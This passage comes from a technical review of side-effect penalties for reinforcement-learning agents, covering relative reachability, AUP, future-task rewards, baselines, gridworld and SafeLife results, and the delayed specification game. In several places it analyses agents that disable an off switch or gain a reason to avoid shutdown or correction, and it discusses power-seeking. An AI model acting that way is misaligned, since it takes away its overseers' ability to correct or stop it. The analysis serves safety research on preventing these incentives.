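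In their 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for removing the vase and let the episode run for 20 steps. With an inaction baseline from the start, discounted relative reachability made the agent put the vase back, but the stepwise baseline did not. Relative reachability without discounting did not do so either if it penalized only losses, because an agent holding an intact vase can still break it at any time and so has lost nothing. That version did well in all three of their main test environments, but it ignores any damage that the agent could eventually repair.

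Whether offsetting is good depends on whether it undoes the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, but it took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the task reward to capture this distinction. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once when it leaves the belt. The agent would then lose all later reward if it put the vase back and let it break. They argue that it is fair to ask this of the designer, since a task's intended effects are part of what the agent should do.

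Lindner and colleagues make three objections:

- States in which the task is complete can still have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept those side effects.
- Many tasks have no state that marks completion, because the agent earns reward bit by bit along the way.
- An agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

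They also doubt that a designer can reward every consequence of a task. Suppose a robot delivers medicine to a patient who would otherwise have died. Its reward may cover the delivery but not the recovery, which is a large departure from the default. The designer would still have to list the good effects of the task, though this is easier than listing everything the robot must not break.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a compromise for designers who can't write such a reward. The comparison restarts whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, doing nothing means leaving it off, so putting it back counts as damage. In the door example, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the store, so it still has a reason to close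 the door. This works only if task rewards are rare. If the agent received one at every step, the comparison would restart each time, and leaving the door open would again carry no penalty.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, to identify the effects that follow from reaching the goal. The agent would be free to offset any other effects. In the belt example, it could not undo the vase's rescue, but in the store example, it could still close the door it had opened. However, someone has to supply the graph, and the method needs a task with a definite goal.

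*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, discusses comparing the agent with inaction over a limited window of time. Within the window, the agent has a reason to close a door it has just opened. It has no reason to reverse something it did long ago, when reversal could do severe harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on the change. But damage that appears after the window ends isn't penalised, so choosing the window's length involves a trade-off.

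### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is a poor default for a driver, though it is harmless for a cleaning robot. In Vika's driving example, an agent starts in a stationary car and has to reach the other end of a straight road. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead, and once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent intervenes. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default and adds no penalty. If the default is instead measured from the start, the car stays parked and the pedestrian lives, so the agent has a reason to brake.

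But the car may already be moving when the agent takes over from a human driver, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The reference agent then crashes as well. Most later tasks are impossible after a crash, so the minimum in the formula gives the real agent no future-task reward for them either. The task reward may keep the car on the road, but the future-task reward now does little to prevent side effects. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues gave a milder version of this problem for the stepwise baseline, in which an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have wrecked the car and spilled the coffee anyway.

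Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a policy known to be safe, and that designing one for tasks with continuous control is an open problem. For Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline policy instead represents what happens by default, and a bad default outcome is not a side effect because the agent did not cause it. This is reasonable for the diner's sushi but much less so for a driver who lets go of the wheel, since people would hold the driver responsible for the crash. A safe baseline would handle the car better, but the designer would have to judge which outcomes are acceptable, and impact penalties were meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

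Another option is to compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Armstrong and Levinstein defined inaction this way in 2017. For the moving car, this could mean that the human driver kept driving, which is a far better default than an empty driver's seat. It also accounts for the way an agent's mere presence can change what people do, as Lindner and colleagues note. But the agent has to predict what people would have done without it, rather than just simulate choosing an action that does nothing. This prediction gets harder the longer people have relied on the agent.

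*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those of any action the agent could take. This avoids treating a motionless agent as an absent one. The *baseline value* is the expected value of that world to people, who can still act in it, and an agent that achieves less has made things worse. However, the paper uses this baseline to judge an agent's performance, and calculating it requires the true reward, which the designer of a side-effect penalty doesn't have.

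Other proposals replace inaction with some ordinary behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road as the default in the winding road example, but they find it hard to define such a default without referring to the task. In a comment on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and comparing the agent with it at each step. The designer would then have to make sure the simpler policy was safe.

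*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a separate default for each kind of action a software agent can take. The default keeps the action's purpose but commits the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. Instead of sending an email, the agent would save a draft, and instead of deleting a database table, it would log the proposed change. The charge for an action is the difference between its risk and the risk of its default. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so the operator can't pick a convenient one after seeing the charge. The working paper develops the theory and leaves the experiments to a companion paper. Its examples all come from office and financial software, where saving a draft is possible. A driver approaching a bend has no equivalent option, because the car keeps moving while the turn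 awaits approval.

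## Related measures and what the experiments found

The future-task reward was not the first penalty to compare an agent with a copy that did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed relative reachability in 2018, and AUP followed in 2019. Both have the form

$$d(s, s') = \sum_i w_i\, f\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $V_i$ measures how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ from a state, and $w_i$ is that goal's weight. The function $f$ determines which changes count. With $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$ the agent pays only for losing ability, and with $f(x) = |x|$ it pays for gaining ability as well.

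### Relative reachability

Relative reachability treats every state as a goal, gives all goals the same weight and counts only losses:

$$d_{RR}(s, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s', g) - \text{Reach}(s, g),\; 0\big)$$

$\text{Reach}(s, g)$ is the discounted ability to get from $s$ to $g$. Once a box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it gets a larger penalty for pushing the box there than for pushing it to the right. In the revised 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with 20 random seeds. The agents with this penalty pushed the box to the right under all three baselines.

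In a deterministic world, this penalty and the future-task reward with a reference agent are two ways of writing the same comparison. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, the smaller one equals $b - \max(b - a, 0)$. If $a$ is the real agent's value for a goal and $b$ is the reference agent's, averaging over equally likely goals gives

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_i \min\big(V_i^*(s_T), V_i^*(s'_T)\big) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_i V_i^*(s'_T) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_T, s'_T)$$

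The first term on the right depends only on the reference agent, so the real agent can raise its score only by lowering $d_{RR}$. In the vase room with four goals, the reference agent scores 0.819, and the real agent's relative reachability penalty and future-task score add up to that number whether or not it breaks the vase. Finishing with the vase intact gives a penalty of 0.086 and a score of 0.733, while breaking it gives a penalty of 0.414 and a score of 0.405.

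The equality holds for one state at a time, but the two methods still differ over a whole task. Relative reachability applies the full penalty at every step, whereas the factor $D$ in the future-task reward gives the steps weights that add up to 1. Suppose an agent has unavoidably lost some ability and the penalty is 0.1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted penalties under relative reachability total 0.19 over two steps and 0.34 over four. Under the future-task reward, they total 0.1 however long the task takes. Relative reachability therefore gives the agent an extra incentive to finish quickly, which can favor a shortcut through something fragile.

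The equality also holds only if the reference agent has done nothing since the start. In the stepwise mode, the baseline state follows from the agent's previous state, so the agent can influence the first term on the right side of the equality. For example, it could take the sushi off the belt so that later baseline states still contain sushi. Relative reachability has no such term, and in the 2019 tests it worked well with the stepwise baseline in the restaurant.

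The two measures also differ when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, the risky route was worth 0.745 and the steady one 0.729. If the real agent has only the risky route and the reference agent has only the steady one, relative reachability adds no penalty, because the real agent's route is worth slightly more. Under the future-task reward, the goal is worth 0.660, so the real agent still loses 0.069.

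### What AUP's absolute value changes

AUP doesn't require goals to be states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, let the designer supply any set of auxiliary reward functions. For auxiliary reward $i$, let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the highest expected return the agent can get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues that reward as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

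$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big|\, Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \,\big|$$

and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

Dividing the penalty by the total value of doing nothing keeps it from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They did not assume that the auxiliary set contained the reward people want.

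Taking the absolute value penalises improvements as well as losses. In the vase room, with the same four goals and the reference agent that stays at the start, a robot that has walked around the vase to the finish is closer to the goal of standing there with the vase intact. Relative reachability does not penalise this gain and gives a penalty of 0.086. Taking the absolute value doubles the penalty to 0.172. For a robot that has broken the vase, the penalty rises only from 0.414 to 0.461. The gap between careful and careless behaviour therefore narrows, because the robot is now also penalised for going where its task required.

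Turner and colleagues accept this drawback because they want the penalty to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. Once it is off, it can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them. Taking the absolute value of the change penalizes this increase, which a penalty that counts only losses would not do.

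The future-task reward has the same gap as relative reachability here. After shutdown the reference agent can't reach any goal, so the real agent gets no future-task reward whether or not it disables the switch. Its choice then depends on the reward for the current task, which it can earn only by staying on.

Catching this behaviour also requires looking far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent remains on, and $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing longer rollouts fixes this, because an agent that keeps doing nothing is eventually shut down.

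Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, each testing for one fault: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. By default they used 30 random auxiliary rewards. AUP with nine-step rollouts achieved the best outcome in all five. When they changed the penalty to count only losses, the agent failed only the off-switch test. When they used a baseline of inaction from the start, the agent failed only the rescued-vase test.

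Relative reachability failed both of those tests. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value, so their comparison provides little evidence about whether random rewards are better goals than states. But five random rewards were enough to protect the box, which shows that the goals needn't resemble anything people want, at least in worlds this small.

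Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern in the off-switch environment. With a baseline of inaction from the start, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left the switch alone if the penalty counted all differences. The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalizing every difference can hinder changes people would welcome.

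### Empowerment and the swapped vase

*Empowerment* measures an agent's control over its environment without listing any goals. It is the maximal mutual information between the agent's actions and the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S' \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the resulting state, and $p(a)$ is the probability of each choice. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about the result from knowing the actions. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about any of four states has an empowerment of 2 bits.

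An agent rewarded for empowerment would avoid many irreversible actions, but it would also take the diner's sushi to keep more states available. Krakovna and colleagues consider penalizing only a drop in empowerment below the baseline, but give an example where this fails. The agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase falls off the end and breaks.

Suppose that by default the diner eats the sushi, and the agent can then reach four arrangements of the room, all with an intact vase. After the swap it can reach four different arrangements, all with the sushi intact and the vase broken. Empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

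The future-task reward with a reference agent detects the swap. If the eight arrangements are equally likely goals and we ignore distances, the default score is 0.5. After the swap, the real agent and the reference agent have no reachable goal in common, so the score is 0. Without the reference agent, the average over goals is 0.5 before and after the swap because gains on some goals cancel losses on others, so the future-task reward fails to detect the broken vase, just as empowerment does.

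Researchers also disagree about whether control should raise or lower an agent's reward. According to Turner and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues considered making the agent reduce its empowerment, on the grounds that greater control tends to bring larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

### The 2020 gridworld tests

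Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in five gridworlds: the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase, the box environment and the two coin puzzles. They compared agents that had no added reward, the reversibility reward, or the future-task reward with or without a baseline policy. They calculated the future-task reward using both exact values and the neural network's estimates.

The experiments used 10 random seeds for each exact agent and 50 for each neural agent. Training lasted 50,000 episodes, except in the coin puzzles, where exact agents trained for a million and neural agents for 100,000. Each agent's weight $\beta$ was the largest of eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 that still let it earn the full task reward, or 90% of it for neural agents. The results are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring.

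| Added reward | Restaurant: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two boxes: side effects | Three boxes: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future task, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, neural, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
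| Future task, neural, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Every exact agent learned the best policy for its reward, so its scores of zero side effects mean that the reward itself favours the careful route in these worlds. The neural agent's results also reflect the network's errors. Compared with an agent that had no added reward, the neural agent caused 88% fewer side effects in the vase room but only 65% fewer in the puzzle with three boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on that puzzle, so the neural approximation was least reliable where it was the only method available.

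The average of 0.12 probably means that about 6 of the 50 trained agents broke the vase every time and the other 44 never did, rather than that every agent broke it in one episode out of eight. The agents had stopped exploring, and nothing in the room happens by chance, so each trained agent should do the same thing in every episode. The reported margin of ±0.05 is also about what 50 all-or-nothing results would produce. If so, a designer could identify a bad agent from one trial run.

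The restaurant result of 0.05 has a margin of only ±0.01, too small for the same explanation, so some of those agents probably interfered only occasionally. The drop from 0.64 to 0.05 is still the clearest evidence that the baseline works with approximate values. The agents estimated the result of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever they had never tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as an exact baseline, but the assumption is usually right in worlds where little moves unless the agent moves it.

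These early results test the idea only indirectly. The experimenters counted side effects they had built into each world, and never tested whether the agent could still do a second task afterward. Their worlds also contained very few things to damage. A good score shows that preserving the ability to reach arbitrary states protects a vase or a box, but leaves open how many of a person's likely future tasks would still be possible in a furnished house.

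### One random goal in the Game of Life

SafeLife, a test suite that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in 2019, is a much harder setting. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create and destroy cells. SafeLife's worlds have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has left.

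Relative reachability in its exact form would require a value for every pair of states, which is hopeless at this size. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, instead used AUP with a single auxiliary reward, which they built without choosing a goal:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, learned to reduce each view to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
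3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with the AUP penalty. The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 along the way.

The real task was to create grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. The task reward did not depend on green cells. The experimenters measured side effects by the damage to green patterns, comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have developed naturally. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score.

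The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty. For each task, the experimenters generally averaged results over four sets of eight environments, with five random seeds per set.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
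| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value. In the second and third tasks, where the patterns don't change by themselves, it caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing because the agent wandered erratically. Unlike this method, AUP could handle a changing world and let the agent move crates it could later put back.

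The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain even on the easy task. AUP's side effect score was 27.8% of PPO's in the main comparison, but 52% in a separate set of runs that varied the settings, where the default version of AUP scored 2.19 and PPO scored 4.25. The separate runs used three sets of environments instead of four and averaged over the last 100 episodes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason for designers not to rely on the lower one.

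The main tests used the same environments the agents had trained in. When every episode used a new environment, a version of AUP whose autoencoder compressed each view to 16 numbers had a side effect score of 3.95, about a fifth lower than PPO's 5.04, and earned almost the same reward.

Adding auxiliary rewards produced the most puzzling results. In SafeLife, going from one auxiliary reward to four raised the side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77 and cut the task reward from 30.9 to 9.6. With eight, the side-effect score fell to 1.27, but the agent earned almost no task reward. If AUP works by preserving the ability to do many different things, more auxiliary rewards should help, as they had in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues did not expect the SafeLife results and had no firm explanation for them.

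They suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern reduces the value attainable under most reward functions, including whichever one the designer happens to pick. This would also support the future-task reward, which uses a small sample of goals to represent a much larger set. They also suggest that the penalty may have guided learning in some useful way, since AUP agents sometimes learned the real task faster than PPO. If so, part of the improvement has little to do with preserving options.

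Another test replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a fixed random formula that turns each view into a number. This cut PPO's side effects by 48% when yellow cells appeared at random, but made no difference on the red-cell task. An arbitrary goal can evidently work, but the experiments don't show how to predict which one will.

A stronger penalty did not solve the problem either. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score on the easy task to 0.99, but it also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving.

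### Experiments since 2020

In 2022 researchers tested AUP with agents that learned the true reward only partway through an episode. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses the term "side effect" for something easier to measure. It describes a state as a list of variables, such as the agent's position and whether each plant is alive. The agent learns skills before it has a task, and each skill is meant to change one chosen variable. A skill's side effects are the expected number of other variables that differ between the skill's start and end.

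This penalty ignores what the agent could do afterwards. In the box environment, pushing the box one square to the right and pushing it one square into the corner move it the same distance, so both would receive the same penalty. The future-task reward distinguishes them because only the push into the corner leaves the box stuck. But a penalty on changed variables would penalize the robot for leaving a radio playing, which the future-task reward with a uniform $F$ does not. However, the penalty on changed variables requires a designer to supply the variables and someone to decide which ones a skill may change.

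Colaço Carr and colleagues tested their method in three gridworlds, adding it to three existing ways of learning skills and running each agent 50 times. In one world, the agent had to gather resources without trampling plants. In another, it had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud without tracking too much mud across the floor. The researchers then trained agents on rewards that left out the plants and the mud on the floor. Only agents using skills learned with the new method still did well on the full task. In the mud world, these agents failed when the researchers set the side-effect penalty to zero, so their success there depended on the penalty.

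The experiments also compared the method with one by Hu and colleagues from 2024, which minimizes the mutual information between a skill and the variables it isn't supposed to affect. It has a similar fault to empowerment. If a robot arm knocks over the same cup of coffee whichever skill it uses, the state of the cup gives no information about which skill that was, and the mutual information is zero. In the experiments, agents that learned skills this way trampled plants and left mud behind.

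*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* is closer to the earlier penalties. Its agent learns values for imagined situations, compares them in the stepwise mode, and is penalized only for making things worse. *RLVP* (2026) instead penalizes violations that a program can verify, so its results concern explicit rules. Training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero with every random seed, because an agent can avoid every violation without doing anything useful.

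*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula to language-model agents by replacing the attainable values with scores that other models give each proposed action. Its experiments therefore test whether overseers can restrain an agent, and do not measure which later tasks remain possible after the agent acts. A direct test could let an agent finish one job in a software repository, then compare the success rate on a second job, drawn from a list, with the rate on the same job in an untouched copy of the repository.

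## Preserving future tasks as a way to act under uncertainty about the true reward

In small test worlds, penalizing an agent for losing the ability to do future tasks can protect vases and boxes. Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent with one task should care about tasks nobody has given it because people may want something else done later. Another possible reason is that the agent's current reward may be wrong. If its designers are going to correct the reward, the agent should still be able to act on the correction.

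Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, turns this idea into a *delayed specification game*, which can be used to work out when an uncertain agent does best to keep its options open. But uncertainty alone gives the agent no reason to leave the diner's sushi on the belt.

### The delayed specification game

The game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward function $R$. Both see the state of the world at every step, but only the human knows $R$. The assistant knows the possible reward functions and their probabilities. These probabilities serve as the task distribution, so $F$ denotes them too.

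At each step, the human either does nothing or announces the whole reward function. Neither action affects the world. The announcement comes at a random step $t$, and the assistant cannot influence its timing. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about $R$.

A solution is a policy for the assistant that maximizes expected return over the possible rewards, announcement times and chance events. Once the assistant knows $R$, it can simply follow an optimal policy for $R$, so the remaining problem is how it should act before then. The thesis compares the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who would do well to wait where they can easily reach many likely customers.

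### What the assistant should maximize

Suppose that the announcement comes at step $t$. The assistant collects $R$ in each earlier state, and from then on it gets the optimal value of the state it has reached:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, V_R^*(s_t)$$

The assistant's path up to step $t$ can't depend on $R$, because it knows nothing about $R$ beyond $F$. Each term can therefore be replaced by its average over the possible rewards. $R(s)$ becomes the average reward $\bar R(s)$, and $V_R^*(s)$ becomes the *average optimal value*:

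$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim F}\left[V_R^*(s)\right]$$

For a finite list of tasks, $\bar V(s)$ is the sum $\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$ from the future-task reward. It averages the best return for each reward because the assistant will choose its policy after learning which reward is true. An assistant that never learned $R$ would have to choose one policy for all the candidate rewards. Its expected return would be at most $\bar V(s)$ and usually lower, and the difference is the value of learning $R$.

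Now suppose that at every step from step 1 on, the human makes the announcement with a fixed probability $p$, if it hasn't come already. The assistant is still uninformed after step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and the announcement comes exactly at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$. The expected return is then

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^i \gamma^i\, \bar R(s_i) + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{t-1} p\, \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)$$

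Multiplying everything by $1-p$ doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does adding $p\,\bar V(s_0)$, since every policy begins in $s_0$. The two sums then combine into one:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \big[(1-p)\gamma\big]^i \Big((1-p)\,\bar R(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

Before the announcement, the assistant should therefore act as if its reward in each state were $1-p$ times the average reward plus $p$ times the average optimal value, with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The discount factor is smaller than $\gamma$ because this behaviour matters only while the assistant remains uninformed.

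A fixed $p$ is the natural choice for a designer who knows only the average waiting time, because it gives the distribution that assumes the least among those with that average. With a fixed $p$, the time already spent waiting is irrelevant, so the best behaviour depends only on the present state. This makes the problem much easier, because efficient algorithms exist for ordinary Markov decision processes, while games with hidden information are generally very hard to solve. The assistant still has to compute the optimal value for every candidate reward, and the same computation limits the future-task reward.

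The assistant should consider only average optimal value if all states have the same average reward, and only average reward if all states give it the same control over the future. If the announcement will never come, options have no value, so the assistant should maximize $\bar R$.

### Commit or wait

Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ stands at a fork. One path leads to Commit, a state it can never leave, which gives a reward of 0.6 at every step under any candidate reward function. The other leads to Wait, which gives 0.5 per step and keeps open two further options, left and right, both permanent. One of these gives 1 per step and the other gives 0, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the better one.

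The average optimal value of Commit is $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. In Wait, an agent that has just learned the true reward collects 0.5 and then moves to the better option, which pays 1 at every later step. The average optimal value of Wait is therefore $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$. Without knowing the true reward, the agent would have to pick an option at random, which pays an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total.

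Waiting is the better choice if

$$(1-p) \times 0.5 + 9.5\,p \;>\; (1-p) \times 0.6 + 6\,p$$

which holds for any $p$ above $1/36$, or about 0.028. The table gives the expected returns, counted from the first state after the fork.

| Chance of revelation per step | Average wait in steps | Return from Wait | Return from Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 5.00 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.41 | 6 |
| 0.028 | 36 | 6.00 | 6 |
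| 0.1 | 10 | 7.37 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.09 | 6 |

So the agent should wait even if it expects to learn the truth only after 35 steps, when discounting has shrunk a reward to about a fortieth of its value. Waiting is attractive because the agent loses only 0.1 per step and the better option is worth far more than Commit. It becomes less attractive as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent is 90% sure that the left option is the good one, going there immediately yields an average reward of 0.9 per step, and waiting is better only if $p$ exceeds 0.44.

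The average optimal value has two drawbacks as a measure of what an agent can do. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, correct both with a measure they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim F}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

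This is the average reward per step that the agent can get from the next step on. It is 0.6 in Commit and 1 in Wait.

If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 0.1. The gap between Wait and Commit is 0.4, which is possible only because the agent can't come back from Commit. The argument for keeping options open therefore applies mostly to irreversible actions, because a patient agent loses very little by doing something it can quickly undo.

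### The premises

The game assumes that the announcement comes whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that people can normally reach the agent with a probability of 0.1 per step, but that Wait is in a distant corner where the probability is only 0.01. The formula with $p = 0.1$ gives a return of 7.37 from waiting, but the agent would actually get 5.41, so it should have committed. The thesis warns that an agent that goes too far away may be hard to correct. An agent might also prevent the correction, which the game assumes can't happen.

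Because the agent can't hurry the announcement, asking questions also has no value in the game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) plan with a similar split between an uncertain present and a fully known future. They describe it as an optimistic approximation in general, but identify a special class of problems in which it is exact.

The agent also learns nothing about the true reward from what it sees before the announcement, including the human's silence. In practice, silence is informative. Suppose an owner who dislikes what a robot is doing has a 50% chance of objecting at each step, while a contented owner never objects. A robot that begins with even odds should be 97% confident that its owner is contented after five silent steps. In the delayed game, it would still be at 50%, and might keep giving up reward to preserve options that it almost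 certainly doesn't need.

The prior must also be right, and according to the thesis it is hard to specify. One difficulty is that the formula for the future-task reward includes the designer's written reward as a separate term, alongside the average over future tasks. The delayed game has $\bar R$, the average of all the candidate rewards, in place of the written reward. The two match only if the designer's mistakes cancel out on average. For example, if a robot's written reward ignores a vase, the candidates' rewards and penalties for breaking it would have to cancel out.

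Most people would expect the true reward to penalize breaking vases. If most of the plausible rewards do, $\bar R$ already contains a penalty, and the agent has a reason to walk around the vase even if no announcement ever comes. The prior then discourages some of the side effects that the future-task reward was supposed to discourage without knowledge of what people want.

Dropping the uncertainty about the present task also connects the two formulas. The derivation still works if a known reward $r$ replaces $\bar R$ until a new task arrives. This is much closer to what Krakovna and colleagues had in mind, and the thesis describes their method as approximately a special case, with a uniform distribution over goal states. But the argument then depends on people wanting something else later, rather than on the possibility that the agent's present reward is wrong.

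Finally, the agent has to adopt the revealed reward and pursue it well. The game's solution includes this by definition, but the formula doesn't make a trained agent do it. An agent that adopts the reward may still pursue it poorly. If the agent in the example would earn only 0.6 per step from the better option instead of 1, the average value of Wait drops to 5.9, which is less than the value of Commit, so waiting is the worse choice for every $p$.

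### A baseline that makes no difference

The thesis also writes the solution in a form that looks like a side-effect penalty with a baseline. The assistant can equally well maximize

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - \bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

with the same discount factor, $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the world would be in at step $i$ if the agent had followed the baseline policy from the start. The penalty weight is the odds that the announcement comes at a given step. The thesis says that this weight goes to infinity as $p$ goes to 0, which must be a slip, because the odds go to 0. An agent that expects no correction should not pay to prepare for one.

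The formula resembles the penalties with a reference agent, but the baseline does nothing in it. Added up over all steps, the baseline terms come to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \big[(1-p)\gamma\big]^i\; \mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]$$

This number depends only on the starting state and the baseline policy, so the agent's actions don't affect it. Subtracting it lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The proof in the thesis introduces the baseline by subtracting a constant in this way, and any baseline policy would work.

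The fork shows the same thing in numbers. With $p = 0.1$, the odds are $1/9$. If the baseline is standing in Commit, the formula gives 0.600 per step for Commit and 0.889 for Wait. If the baseline is standing in Wait, it gives 0.211 for Commit and 0.500 for Wait. Changing the baseline from Commit to Wait lowers both rewards by 0.389, so Wait stays ahead by 0.289.

In relative reachability and the future-task reward with a reference agent, the baseline affects behaviour because these methods compare the agent with the baseline separately for each task and ignore any gain over it. A gain on one task therefore can't make up for a loss on another. The delayed game averages over tasks first, so gains can offset losses. It justifies keeping options open, as the future-task reward does without a baseline, but not the filter that stops the agent from taking the diner's sushi.

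In the restaurant example, suppose the true reward is either 1 for every step after the diner has eaten the dish, or 1 for every step that the dish is still whole, perhaps because it belongs to somebody else. Let $q$ be the probability that the dish should stay whole, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. The agent can let the belt run, after which the dish is permanently gone, or hold the dish back and release it later.

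| | Average reward | Average optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Diner has eaten the dish | $1-q$ | $10\,(1-q)$ |
| Agent is holding the dish | $q$ | $9+q$ |

If the two rewards are equally likely, the agent should hold the dish back for any $p$ above 0. With $q = 0.3$, it should do so if $p$ exceeds about 0.15. This behavior is correct by the standards of the game. A person who thought there was a 30% chance that the dish was meant for another table, and expected an answer within a few minutes, might well ask the diner to wait. The agent should let the diner eat regardless of $p$ only when $q$ is below $1/11$.

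### People's actions as evidence

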